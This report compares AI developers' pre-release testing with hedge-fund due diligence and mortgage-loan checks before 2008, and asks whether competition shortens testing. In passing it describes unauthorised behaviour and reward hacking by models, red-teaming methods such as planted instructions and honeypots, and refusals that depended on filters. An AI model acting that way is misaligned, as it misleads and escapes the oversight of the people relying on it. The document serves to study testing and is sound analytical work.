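# Whether race pressure erodes AI developers' testing advantage over investors

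## What can an AI developer check that an investor cannot?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and test them before releasing them to the public. This pre-release testing covers everything a company does to find out how a model behaves. The company runs the model on prepared tasks, tries to provoke misconduct, and often asks outsiders to try as well. But these companies also compete for customers, and longer testing gives rivals more time to release first or catch up. Race pressure is the resulting incentive to release sooner. If it shortens testing, rare faults are the most likely to be missed, since even a short test will usually catch the common ones.

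Investors have dealt with rare faults for much longer than AI developers have. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools whose managers often keep their strategies secret, and investors judge them largely by past returns. A fund can post excellent returns for years while carrying a tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss, that those returns do not reveal. An AI developer seems better placed because it can inspect a model, attack it and rerun it many thousands of times before release. This ability is its testing advantage. The size of the advantage depends partly on what investors can check besides returns.

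### A fund that sells insurance against crashes

A put option on a stock index works like an insurance policy. The buyer pays a premium, and the seller must pay out if the index falls below an agreed level. When that level is well below today's price, the seller keeps the premium nearly every month but loses heavily in a crash.

The best-known example built on this trade is Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund in the economist Andrew Lo's *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001). The fund only sells such options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at levels about 7% below the current price. Lo simulated this strategy using actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund gained 2,721%, against 367% for the index, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months, against 36 for the index. Its Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk, was 1.94,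 about double the index's 0.98. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, around the time of Russia's debt default, but it finished the year up 87.3%, which an investor might well have taken as proof of resilience.

A simpler fund shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a fund has a 1% chance of ruin each month, independent of other months, and otherwise earns a steady return. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.99^60, or about 55%, and its chance of surviving ten is about 30%. If it earns 1.01% a month more than a safe investment, the extra return exactly offsets the risk. After five years, the surviving funds are about 83% ahead of the safe investment and the others have nothing left, so investors as a group are no better off than if they had bought the safe one. Yet more than half of these funds will show sixty good months in a row. Even with a 5% monthly chance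 of ruin, about one fund in twenty would have a clean five-year record, so by the usual statistical standard such a record rules out only monthly risks above roughly 5%.

Waiting for more data does not help much. Lo calculated that if an event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, an investor would need a 475-year record to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point (0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475).

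Foster and Young (2007) generalized this kind of example in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proving that a manager with no skill can copy the returns of any skilled manager for a long time without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. To multiply the fund by a factor x this year, beyond what a safe investment yields, he sells options that pay out only in some unlikely event, adds the premiums to the fund, and keeps just enough in it to cover the full payout. He chooses options that bring in 1 − 1/x dollars of premium per dollar of promised payout. If the event does not occur, the fund has grown by exactly a factor of x. If it does, the fund is empty. The premium per dollar of payout is at least as large as the probability of the payout, so the fund survives the year with probability at least 1/x, and over several years these probabilities multiply. A manager who fakes an extra 10% a year therefore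 has at least a 38.6% chance (1/1.1^10) of going ten years without a payout. On a $100 million fund, with the common fee of 2% of assets and 20% of gains, he can expect to earn somewhat more than $40 million over the decade while adding nothing for his clients.

Foster and Young found flaws in each of the usual remedies. Paying bonuses only when the fund reaches a new high does not help, because an imitator's fund can rise every year until the year it collapses. If investors delay the bonus, the fake gains compound at just the rate that offsets the chance of collapse. Making managers invest their own money does not change the ratio of the imitator's earnings to the skilled manager's. A large enough fine for bad results, with the money set aside in advance, would deter a risk-neutral imitator, but it would also drive away a skilled manager, who would do better to invest that money for himself.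 Their later version of the argument, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay contract can separate skilled from unskilled managers on return histories alone; investors also need to see positions and strategies. The problem can arise without fraud, because a manager who sincerely believes he can outguess the market may produce the same record as one who knows he cannot.

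### From funds to models

The argument applies to AI through selection. A developer trains many versions of a model and keeps those that score well, and customers move to the product that gets the most work done. Suppose some habit raises scores on ordinary tasks but leads to serious harm once in many thousands of uses. People who choose by observed performance will tend to choose models with that habit, without wanting or noticing it. Luck also distorts the choice when there are many candidates. Lo calculated that among thirty funds with no skill, the best performer will on average show a Sharpe ratio of 2.04, higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

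The analogy is weak in one respect. A seller of crash insurance earns more because buyers pay him to bear the risk. A model's rare faults may not bring a similar advantage, and when they don't, selection fails to remove them but doesn't favour them.

Some faults seem to bring benefits. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers presumably want that persistence. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its training score by an unintended shortcut, is rewarded in training almost by definition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026)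 measured one variety, "calculator hacking", at about 35 in every 100,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A casual tester could easily miss a fault that rare, but it is common enough to matter across millions of conversations.

The reply to the argument is that Foster and Young's result applies only to people who see nothing but returns. A developer can do more than watch a model's score, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to it.

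### The developer's powers beside the investor's

During training, a developer saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and releases the final one to the public. Since a checkpoint is a file, the developer can copy it, run it in the same situation 1,000 times, and count how often it behaves badly. If the situation triggers bad behaviour in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000. An investor watching a fund with a 1% monthly risk would need 83 years to collect as many observations.

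Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built a forecasting method on this. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off just after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across their GPT-5-series releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Exact rates were harder to predict. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low, apparently in large part because the simulated environment differed from the real product.

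Released models also answer far more queries than any test contains. To forecast risk at that scale, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. They fitted a line through the ten queries with the highest chances, on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and more testing has other limits, but an investor with sixty monthly returns would have far less to extrapolate from.

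An investor who knows a fund's strategy can also rerun it on past prices, as Lo did, or on an invented crash. But the market has only one history to test against, and a test on an invented crash is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

A developer can also change one condition and hold the rest fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, received several variants of the successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. All had the same underlying checkpoint, but one ran without the separate filters for biological content, one ran without any biological safeguards, and others had the full set meant for the public. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so a tester with only the finished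 product would have seen nothing wrong and would not have known how much the refusals depended on the filters.

Investors can study only the variation in the historical record, but returns alone can still reveal a hidden risk. Lo split the monthly returns of hedge-fund indexes by whether the S&P 500 had risen or fallen. Funds in emerging-market shares moved by only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the index, which looks like near-independence from the market, but by 1.49% for each 1% fall. This method works only if the record contains enough falls, and months when markets fall differ from other months in many ways at once.

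Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully or break its safeguards, has no real equivalent in investing. Jones and colleagues had one model write hundreds of thousands of queries to get instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances from other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests, covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation, malicious instructions planted in material the model reads, and a honeypot (bait that a well-behaved model should leave alone). Testers also use elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and fine-tuning (a little extra training) so that a clumsy test does not understate what a model can do.

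An investor cannot crash the market to see how a fund responds, but can question the manager closely before investing. This due diligence has become more thorough than outsiders may expect. Hedge Fund Law Report's *How Are Your Peers Responding to the Most Intrusive Requests* describes prospective investors who examine a manager's operations in depth and ask for sensitive documents. Investors can also ask what the fund would lose if the index fell by a fifth, but they depend on the manager's honesty and competence for the answer, whereas a red-teamer sees the model's response directly.

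The developer's most distinctive ability is to look inside the model. It can record the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and search them for patterns associated with, say, deception, even when the text looks innocent. Jones and colleagues used a simpler, related method. Before a model produces a word, it computes a probability for every word it might produce, and they used these probabilities to calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. This method reads only the last step of the computation, but it gives a tester information that no transcript contains.

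For an investor, the inside of a fund is its list of positions, and many investors see part of that list. *Hedge Fund Voluntary Disclosure*, a study of 3,234 letters that 434 funds sent to their investors between 1995 and 2011, found letters that reported holdings and risk exposures as well as returns. Some investors use a managed account, which KPMG (2015) compares to a segregated portfolio in ordinary share and bond investing, with the investor taking the lead on terms. Such an investor controls the account directly and could forbid the sale of put options. This openness does not seem to reduce returns much, since *Is there a cost to transparency* found no evidence that funds willing to accept managed accounts have lower returns.

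Seeing Capital Decimation Partners' positions would immediately reveal its strategy. Lo therefore invented Capital Decimation Partners II, which holds 500 securities and does not need to trade options. The fund buys more of a share as its price falls, partly with borrowed money, and sells as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the payoff of a put option it has sold. A client who read the weekly reports would probably think the manager was looking for underpriced shares. Lo concluded that "total position transparency does not imply risk transparency", and this is even more true of neural networks. An option contract states what the seller owes at every level of the index, but nobody can yet tell from a large model's internal numbers what it will do in a situation it has not encountered. An investor with full access to a fund may therefore be better able to predict its risks than a developer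 is to predict what a model will do.

Testing matters in practice because the developer can withhold release. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An investor can also refuse to invest or ask for the money back, although *Hedge Fund Governance* describes investors' frustration in 2008, when numerous managers suddenly blocked withdrawals. But an investor's refusal protects only one portfolio, since the fund carries on with other people's money, while a developer's refusal keeps the model from every customer.

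A developer that refuses to go ahead also loses time. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by about six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

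### When the advantage counts

The developer can find out far more than the investor can, but delay costs it money, and its interests are closer to those of the fund manager, who also knows the product best and earns money when others accept it. A developer that can inspect its product may still not do so, just as some financial firms did not look when they could have.

External evaluators and safety frameworks partly address this worry. An external evaluator is a government institute or independent organisation that tests a developer's model. Besides SecureBio, examples include the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which both tested GPT-6 Astra. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one group of evaluations for "High" biological capability and another for "Critical",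 the more serious level. In passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A framework somewhat limits the developer's choices before the results come in, though the developer writes the rules and also judges whether a model has reached a threshold.

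The testing advantage counts in a given release only if three conditions hold. The developer and its evaluators must test enough to find the faults that matter. They must test the final checkpoint with the safeguards the public will get, or a version close enough that the findings still apply. And the results must be able to lead the developer to change the model, add safeguards or stop the release.

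SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra bears on all three conditions. Its testing window lasted 22 days, from first access on 26 October 2026 to release on 17 November. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November, which left eleven days to test something close to the final product. After it reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. It is harder to tell whether 22 days was enough, because the report can describe only the faults that SecureBio found. Race pressure could undermine any one of the conditions without affecting the others. A developer might shorten the window, alter the model after the tests, or release it despite the results.

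## Which checks did financial firms skip under competition?

Some financial firms, like AI developers and unlike outside investors in a fund, can examine their products before selling them. Before the 2008 crash, American mortgage lenders, the banks that bought their loans and the agencies that rated the resulting securities could all have looked harder at loans that later went bad, and some firms did look but sold the loans anyway.

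### Who could look inside a mortgage

New Century was once the second-largest American lender to subprime borrowers, meaning people with weak credit. Such lenders sold most of their loans to investment banks. A bank gathered thousands of loans into a pool and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments, a process called securitization. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) reports that the securitized share of subprime lending rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006. The bank divided each pool into layers called tranches. Losses reached the bottom tranche first, so a rating agency such as Moody's could give the top tranche its highest grade, AAA, even when the loans were risky.

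The lender knew most about a loan, because it had the application and could call the borrower's employer. The bank could open the files in any pool it was considering buying. The rating agencies could have asked for the same files, but *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, reports that they neither reviewed individual loans nor checked that the loans were what the banks claimed. Investors received a prospectus, which typically included a warning that a "substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the lender's rules but left out how few loans anyone had checked.

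An AI developer both makes the product, as the lender does, and decides whether to sell it, as the bank does. A rating agency is closer to an external evaluator because it judges what another firm has made. But it also resembles a developer in that it sells a product, the rating, whose quality users cannot easily check.

New Century's own quality assurance staff found severe errors in the loans they audited, including evidence of predatory lending. A senior executive recommended removing their results from the company's statistics on loan performance, and the company later closed the quality assurance department. New Century's internal auditors rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews in one year, and the head of the lending business then cut the auditors' budget.

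### Small samples and waived failures

Before buying a pool of loans, a bank usually had someone review part of it. Clayton Holdings did much of this work, and its former president, Keith Johnson, put its market share at 50% to 70%, HuffPost reported. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, described the procedure to the Commission (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The bank chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool, and did not usually tell Clayton whether it had picked the loans at random or because they looked doubtful. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's own rules, any extra limits the bank had set, and the law.

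A loan received grade 1 if it met the rules and grade 2 if it broke a rule but had a compensating strength, such as a high income alongside a large loan. It received grade 3 if it broke a rule without a sufficient compensating strength. The lender could then send missing papers or argue for a better grade. Finally, the bank and the lender settled the purchase on a call that Clayton generally did not join. At this stage the bank could grant a waiver, which meant accepting a loan that had failed the review.

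The bank and the lender also negotiated the sample size. According to observers cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, as lending became concentrated in fewer firms, those firms gained bargaining power and could insist on smaller samples. Richard Bowen, who supervised checks on purchased loans at Citigroup, testified that the bank usually ignored its own minimum sample size.

Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* reports that 54% met the rules, 18% had compensating strengths and 28% failed. Banks waived 39% of the failures, so about 11% of the reviewed loans, or roughly 100,000, went through after failing. The Commission's published figures show that the rates varied considerably from bank to bank.

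| Bank | Reviewed loans that failed | Failed loans that the bank waived |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| Credit Suisse | 32% | 33% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| WaMu | 27% | 29% |
| Lehman | 26% | 37% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| Merrill Lynch | 23% | 32% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| Total bank sample | 28% | 39% |

Johnson blamed competition, telling the Commission that banks often waived failures to stay on good terms with the lender, which might otherwise sell its loans to a competitor. "Probably the seller had more power than the Wall Street issuer," he said. He was well placed to know, but he was describing other people's motives after the fact, to an official inquiry.

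His former colleague Beal offered a more innocent explanation, which was that some banks had responded to falling standards by adding their own rules, and stricter rules produce more failures and, after a second look, more waivers. She also warned that deals from different banks might not be directly comparable. A loan could also fail for a trivial reason, such as a credit score of 640 when the rules required 650. Clayton complained that analysts had misread its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

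The waiver rate is therefore a poor measure of recklessness, but strict grading does not excuse what banks told investors. In many prospectuses, banks indicated that the loans either met the lender's rules or had compensating strengths, but neither was true of the waived loans. According to the Department of Justice, employees at the French bank Société Générale had received information that a substantial number of loans in a pool broke the lender's rules without adequate compensating strengths. The bank described its review process to potential investors without disclosing this.

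Small samples may have let through far more bad loans than waivers did. Suppose a bank draws 500 loans at random from a pool of 5,000, and Clayton's overall rates apply. Of the 500 loans, 140 fail, and the bank waives 55 and sends back 85. About 1,260 of the 4,500 unreviewed loans would also have failed. The review lowers the share of failing loans in the pool from 28% to about 27%. If the bank had waived none, the share would have fallen only to about 26%.

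Naked Capitalism's *Rating Agencies, the Subprime Blame Game, and Fishy FCIC Testimony* (2010) observes that almost every subprime deal of the boom years had 10% to 20% of its loans reviewed, and almost every one failed anyway. A random sample of 500 loans was large enough to reveal the problem, since the standard error of the failure rate is only two percentage points, but the bank then needed to open the rest of the files or refuse the pool. Beal said that clients negotiated larger samples "on occasion". If a bank had deliberately sampled doubtful loans, the unopened ones would have been better than the sample's failure rate implied, but the bank would still have had no direct evidence about them.

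A bank also had a reason to look for flawed loans and still buy them. Beal said that getting better prices was one of the main uses of Clayton's reviews. A bank that bought flawed loans at a discount and sold securities based on them at full price would have profited as long as investors did not learn of the flaws. Beal knew of no case in which Clayton's reports had reached investors or rating agencies.

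Fremont, another lender, put loans that banks had rejected into later pools until buyers had rejected them three times. If each buyer sampled 10% of a pool at random, a loan rejected once had a 99% chance of being sold in one of the next two pools, because both buyers would have had to sample it to keep it out (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%).

### Models fitted to safer loans

Banks and rating agencies could avoid reviewing loan files partly because they had statistical models that predicted defaults from a few recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. These models are fitted to past loans, so if lenders chose past borrowers more carefully than current ones, the models will underestimate the risk that current borrowers default.

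Suppose half the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and default 2% of the time, while the others have shaky jobs and default 10% of the time. A careful lender asks about the job and turns the second group away, so the historical record shows a 2% default rate for that score. When lenders stop asking, both groups get loans and the true rate rises to 6%, but a model based on that record still predicts 2% because its inputs haven't changed.

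Rajan, Seru and Vig found this pattern in securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. As securitization spread, lenders increasingly set interest rates by recorded facts alone. A default model fitted to earlier loans then predicted too few defaults on later ones, particularly for borrowers with low credit scores or little documentation, for whom a lender's own enquiries matter most. A firm could have caught this error by comparing the model's predictions with the newest loans or by rereading the loan files.

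House prices were a larger problem. Many of the newer loans would perform only if prices kept rising and borrowers could refinance at a low rate. A national fall in prices could therefore make many borrowers default together, even in a varied pool. This was the hidden tail risk in mortgage securities, much like the crash risk in Lo's imaginary fund. Reviewing more loan files could have shown how many borrowers would be in trouble if prices fell, but not how likely such a fall was.

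Competition cannot fully explain this error. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had no customers to lose to a rival, yet they argued in an internal memo that even a large fall in house prices would not cause widespread defaults, because owners had so much equity in their homes. The rating agencies also had commercial incentives to be optimistic, but they might have made much the same mistake without those incentives.

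### Choosing the more lenient rater

Johnson offered Clayton's findings to the rating agencies during the boom. By his account, they called the data "great" but did not want it, presumably because it would have lowered their ratings and cost them business. He was trying to sell them a product, and they might have declined because he pitched it poorly. But his account is plausible, because the bank that issued a security chose and paid the agencies that rated it, so a strict agency could lose the next deal to a more generous one.

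This arrangement inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies rate the same security with independent, normally distributed errors, and the bank publishes only the higher rating. The published rating will be too high on average by 0.56 standard deviations of an agency's error. With three agencies, the figure rises to 0.85. An agency that notices it is losing business may relax its standards, which adds to the bias.

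*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, which was taking business from the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. It uses differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time to study corporate bond ratings. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

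This is fairly direct evidence that a new rival can lower the quality of established firms' checks. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were becoming less reliable for other reasons. The effect could also be different for mortgage securities. A few large banks brought the agencies many deals each, so losing one of them would have cost an agency much more than losing one corporate borrower.

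A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools assets such as the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities and issues new tranches, many of them rated AAA. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA share that a leading agency's own model implied for 916 CDOs with the share the agency allowed. The agency often allowed a larger share than its model implied, especially where the model's share was lowest. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down.

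These adjustments resemble the banks' waivers, since in both cases a firm ran a check and then overrode the result. An adjustment can be legitimate, because an analyst may know something the model leaves out, but then the adjusted CDOs should not have done worse than the others. Griffin and Tang's comparison does not show that fear of losing business caused the adjustments, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* names the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks among the causes of inaccurate ratings, alongside faulty models and too few staff and other resources. It also blames rules that restricted some institutions to highly rated securities, which made banks and investors eager for top ratings, whichever agency gave them.

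### How much of this was competition?

A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check them, even if it has no rivals. The Senate subcommittee describes how lenders came to earn their money from fees for making and selling loans instead of from years of repayments. An AI developer keeps running its model after release and deals with complaints about it, so it cannot pass on the risk as completely. The comparison with AI is therefore weaker if the mortgage failures came mostly from selling the risk than if they came mostly from competition.

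Economic theory does not settle whether competition loosens lending standards. When there are more lenders, each bank sees more applicants whom other banks have rejected, which gives it reason to be stricter. During a boom, however, many applicants are new to every bank, and few have been rejected elsewhere. A bank may then find it more profitable to approve everyone than to pay for screening and lose customers while it screens them.

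Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, came closest to testing competition among lenders directly. They used more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to calculate the share that lenders denied each year in each of 387 metropolitan areas. They then compared changes within each area, controlling for national trends, house prices, incomes and unemployment. Subprime lenders denied about half of all applications on average. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of competing lenders, or about 65%, was associated with a fall of 3 percentage points in the subprime denial rate. Comparable increases in applications and house prices were associated with falls of 4 and 2 points, respectively.

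Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also measured newcomers' share of the subprime market. As that share grew, established lenders denied fewer applications. The newcomers could borrow at 2.7%, against 2.9% for the established lenders, and the researchers concluded that the established lenders had lowered their standards to keep up. Lax standards do not seem to have attracted the newcomers, since earlier denial rates were almost unrelated to later entry.

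A lower denial rate might just reflect better applicants, and the data did not include credit scores. So Dell’Ariccia and colleagues used nearly 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate how lenders treated people with a given income, loan size and other characteristics. In later years, subprime lenders facing more competitors still denied fewer people than the estimates predicted. Competition had no clear effect on denials of prime loans, which go to borrowers with good credit. Those borrowers have fuller public credit histories, so this fits the idea that rivalry weakens checks mainly where quality is hard for others to see.

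The result on new lenders deserves some caution, however. When Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) published the paper in a journal, they rewrote the abstract around rapid growth in the demand for credit and dropped the claim about entry. Demand and competition are hard to separate in a boom, because lenders want to open where many people want loans.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues studied loan sales separately from competition. They used a market rule of thumb that made investors more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores of at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, but the lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily. If lenders check borrowers less when they expect to sell the loans, loans just above the cutoff should turn out worse than those just below it.

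From more than a million loans made between 2001 and 2006, the study covered those whose borrowers had supplied few documents. Over twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans above 620 had slightly better scores, but their default rate within two years was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, against an average of 5%. Loans with full documents had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults, presumably because the documents left lenders with less to find out for themselves. The jump in numbers at 620 also shrank while New Jersey and Georgia enforced strict laws against predatory lending, which made loans harder to sell, and it returned after the states relaxed those laws.

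Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this reading. They argue that lenders took the 620 cutoff from the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, and used it to decide which applicants needed closer scrutiny. On this account, loans just above the cutoff did worse because lenders examined them less, whether or not they meant to sell the loans. In a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2011), they add that Fannie and Freddie could enforce their guidelines through software, contracts and monitoring, so selling loans need not lead to careless lending. Keys and his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly mixed loans sold to Fannie and Freddie with loans sold to private banks, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with few documents.

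*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later study that included loans the banks had kept, again found that securitization affected screening of subprime loans with few documents. The case for an effect in that part of the market is reasonably good, but it does not extend to mortgages in general, and a difference of a percentage point in defaults is far too small to account for the crisis by itself.

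Investor demand was another cause. Yields on other highly rated securities were low, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes investors eager for mortgage securities that paid more. Even a lender with no competitors could have sold bad loans to these investors. Competition did increase the pressure further along the chain. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that fees on one common type fell by half as new managers entered, and a manager could maintain his income by putting together more deals.

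Some firms also kept much of the risk. The Commission's conclusions, which the National Credit Union Administration (2015) reprinted in a court filing, describe Merrill Lynch's top managers discovering that the firm held large amounts of mortgage securities they had thought were super-safe. Lehman Brothers held property and property securities worth more than four times its equity. These firms cannot have skipped checks only because someone else would bear the loss. The Commission also blamed poor management, pay that rewarded quick deals, heavy borrowing and passive regulators.

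Firms in the same market also made different choices. JP Morgan waived 51% of its failed loans and Goldman Sachs 29%, although different rules may explain part of the gap. In 2003 Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime lender, found 109 of 271 loans unacceptable in an internal review, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. WaMu's legal department stopped all securitizations by Long Beach until it improved its operations, even though the market was booming and rival lenders kept selling.

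## What does more testing time buy, and what can it not buy?

Clayton's reviewers could spot a bad loan by reading its file. Testers cannot yet find most of a model's faults by inspecting it, so they have to run it and see what it does. More time allows more runs, and a simple formula gives the strongest conclusion testers can draw from runs that reveal no faults.

### How much a clean record rules out

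Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, a tester rules out any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. By the same rule, a hedge fund with sixty good months could still have a monthly risk of ruin of 3/60, or 5%, the figure given earlier.

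If a tester can do 1,000 runs a day, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/7,000, or about 1 in 2,300, after 7 days without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 after 30 days. If people then use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still cause 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million runs without a failure, or 82 years of testing at this pace.

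The bound is the highest rate consistent with the test record. The true rate may be far lower, so it also helps to consider how likely each test is to catch a fault of a given frequency.

| Fault occurs in | Chance that 7 days catch it | Chance that 30 days catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 run in 5,000 | 75% | 99.8% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 7% | 26% |
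| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 3% |

The extra 23 days of testing help most with faults that occur between about once in 5,000 runs and once in 50,000. A week of testing already catches the common faults, and a month of testing will probably still miss those that occur once in a million runs.

### Runs that repeat each other

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and tests often meet neither condition. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran each model 1,048 times, with eight attempts at each of 131 tasks. METR wanted to measure ability. In a search for rare faults, if a fault depended only on the task, all eight attempts would give the same result, and 1,048 runs without a fault would provide only as much evidence as 131 independent runs. The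 upper bound on the fault rate would then be 2.3% instead of 0.3%.

The loss can be much larger. If a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, a tester who tries 7,000 different prompts has a 50% chance of finding the fault. A tester who tries 100 prompts 70 times each also makes 7,000 runs, but has only a 1% chance.

Trying each prompt only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When the researchers took a single answer to each request, built from the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose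 from 0.3% to 17.9%. Rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thorough tester therefore needs many prompts and many runs of each, and the total number of runs is the product of the two.

Failures after release may not be independent either. Someone who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people can then copy it. The average failure rate across all prompts is a poor predictor of how many failures occur on a day when that happens.

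### Days that more computers cannot replace

Independent test runs can happen in parallel, so a tester with ten times as many computers could finish thirty days of runs in three. A developer can get those computers by taking them from other work. External evaluators often cannot speed up their testing this way, because several of them may share one access point with a cap on use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

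Other work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a 30-day programme contains 18 days of independent runs and 12 days of steps that each depend on the one before. With k times as many computers, the programme takes 12 + 18/k days. Ten times as many computers would cut it to about 14 days, but no number of computers could bring it below 12.

Long tasks are one reason for this floor. METR let two of the DeepSeek models use up to eight million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single run. A model that used all of them for writing, at 50 tokens a second, would need 44 hours. Running a thousand copies at once would not make any of them finish sooner, so testers would still have to wait to see a fault that appears only late in a task.

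Elicitation is also sequential, since a tester looks at why one attempt failed before designing the next. METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models, and warned that other tools might bring out much more ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several. More runs with the old software would only have confirmed the 5% figure. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

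Testing also takes longer when a biologist has to judge whether a model's advice would work, or when a laboratory experiment has to finish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra and narrowed its assessment, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

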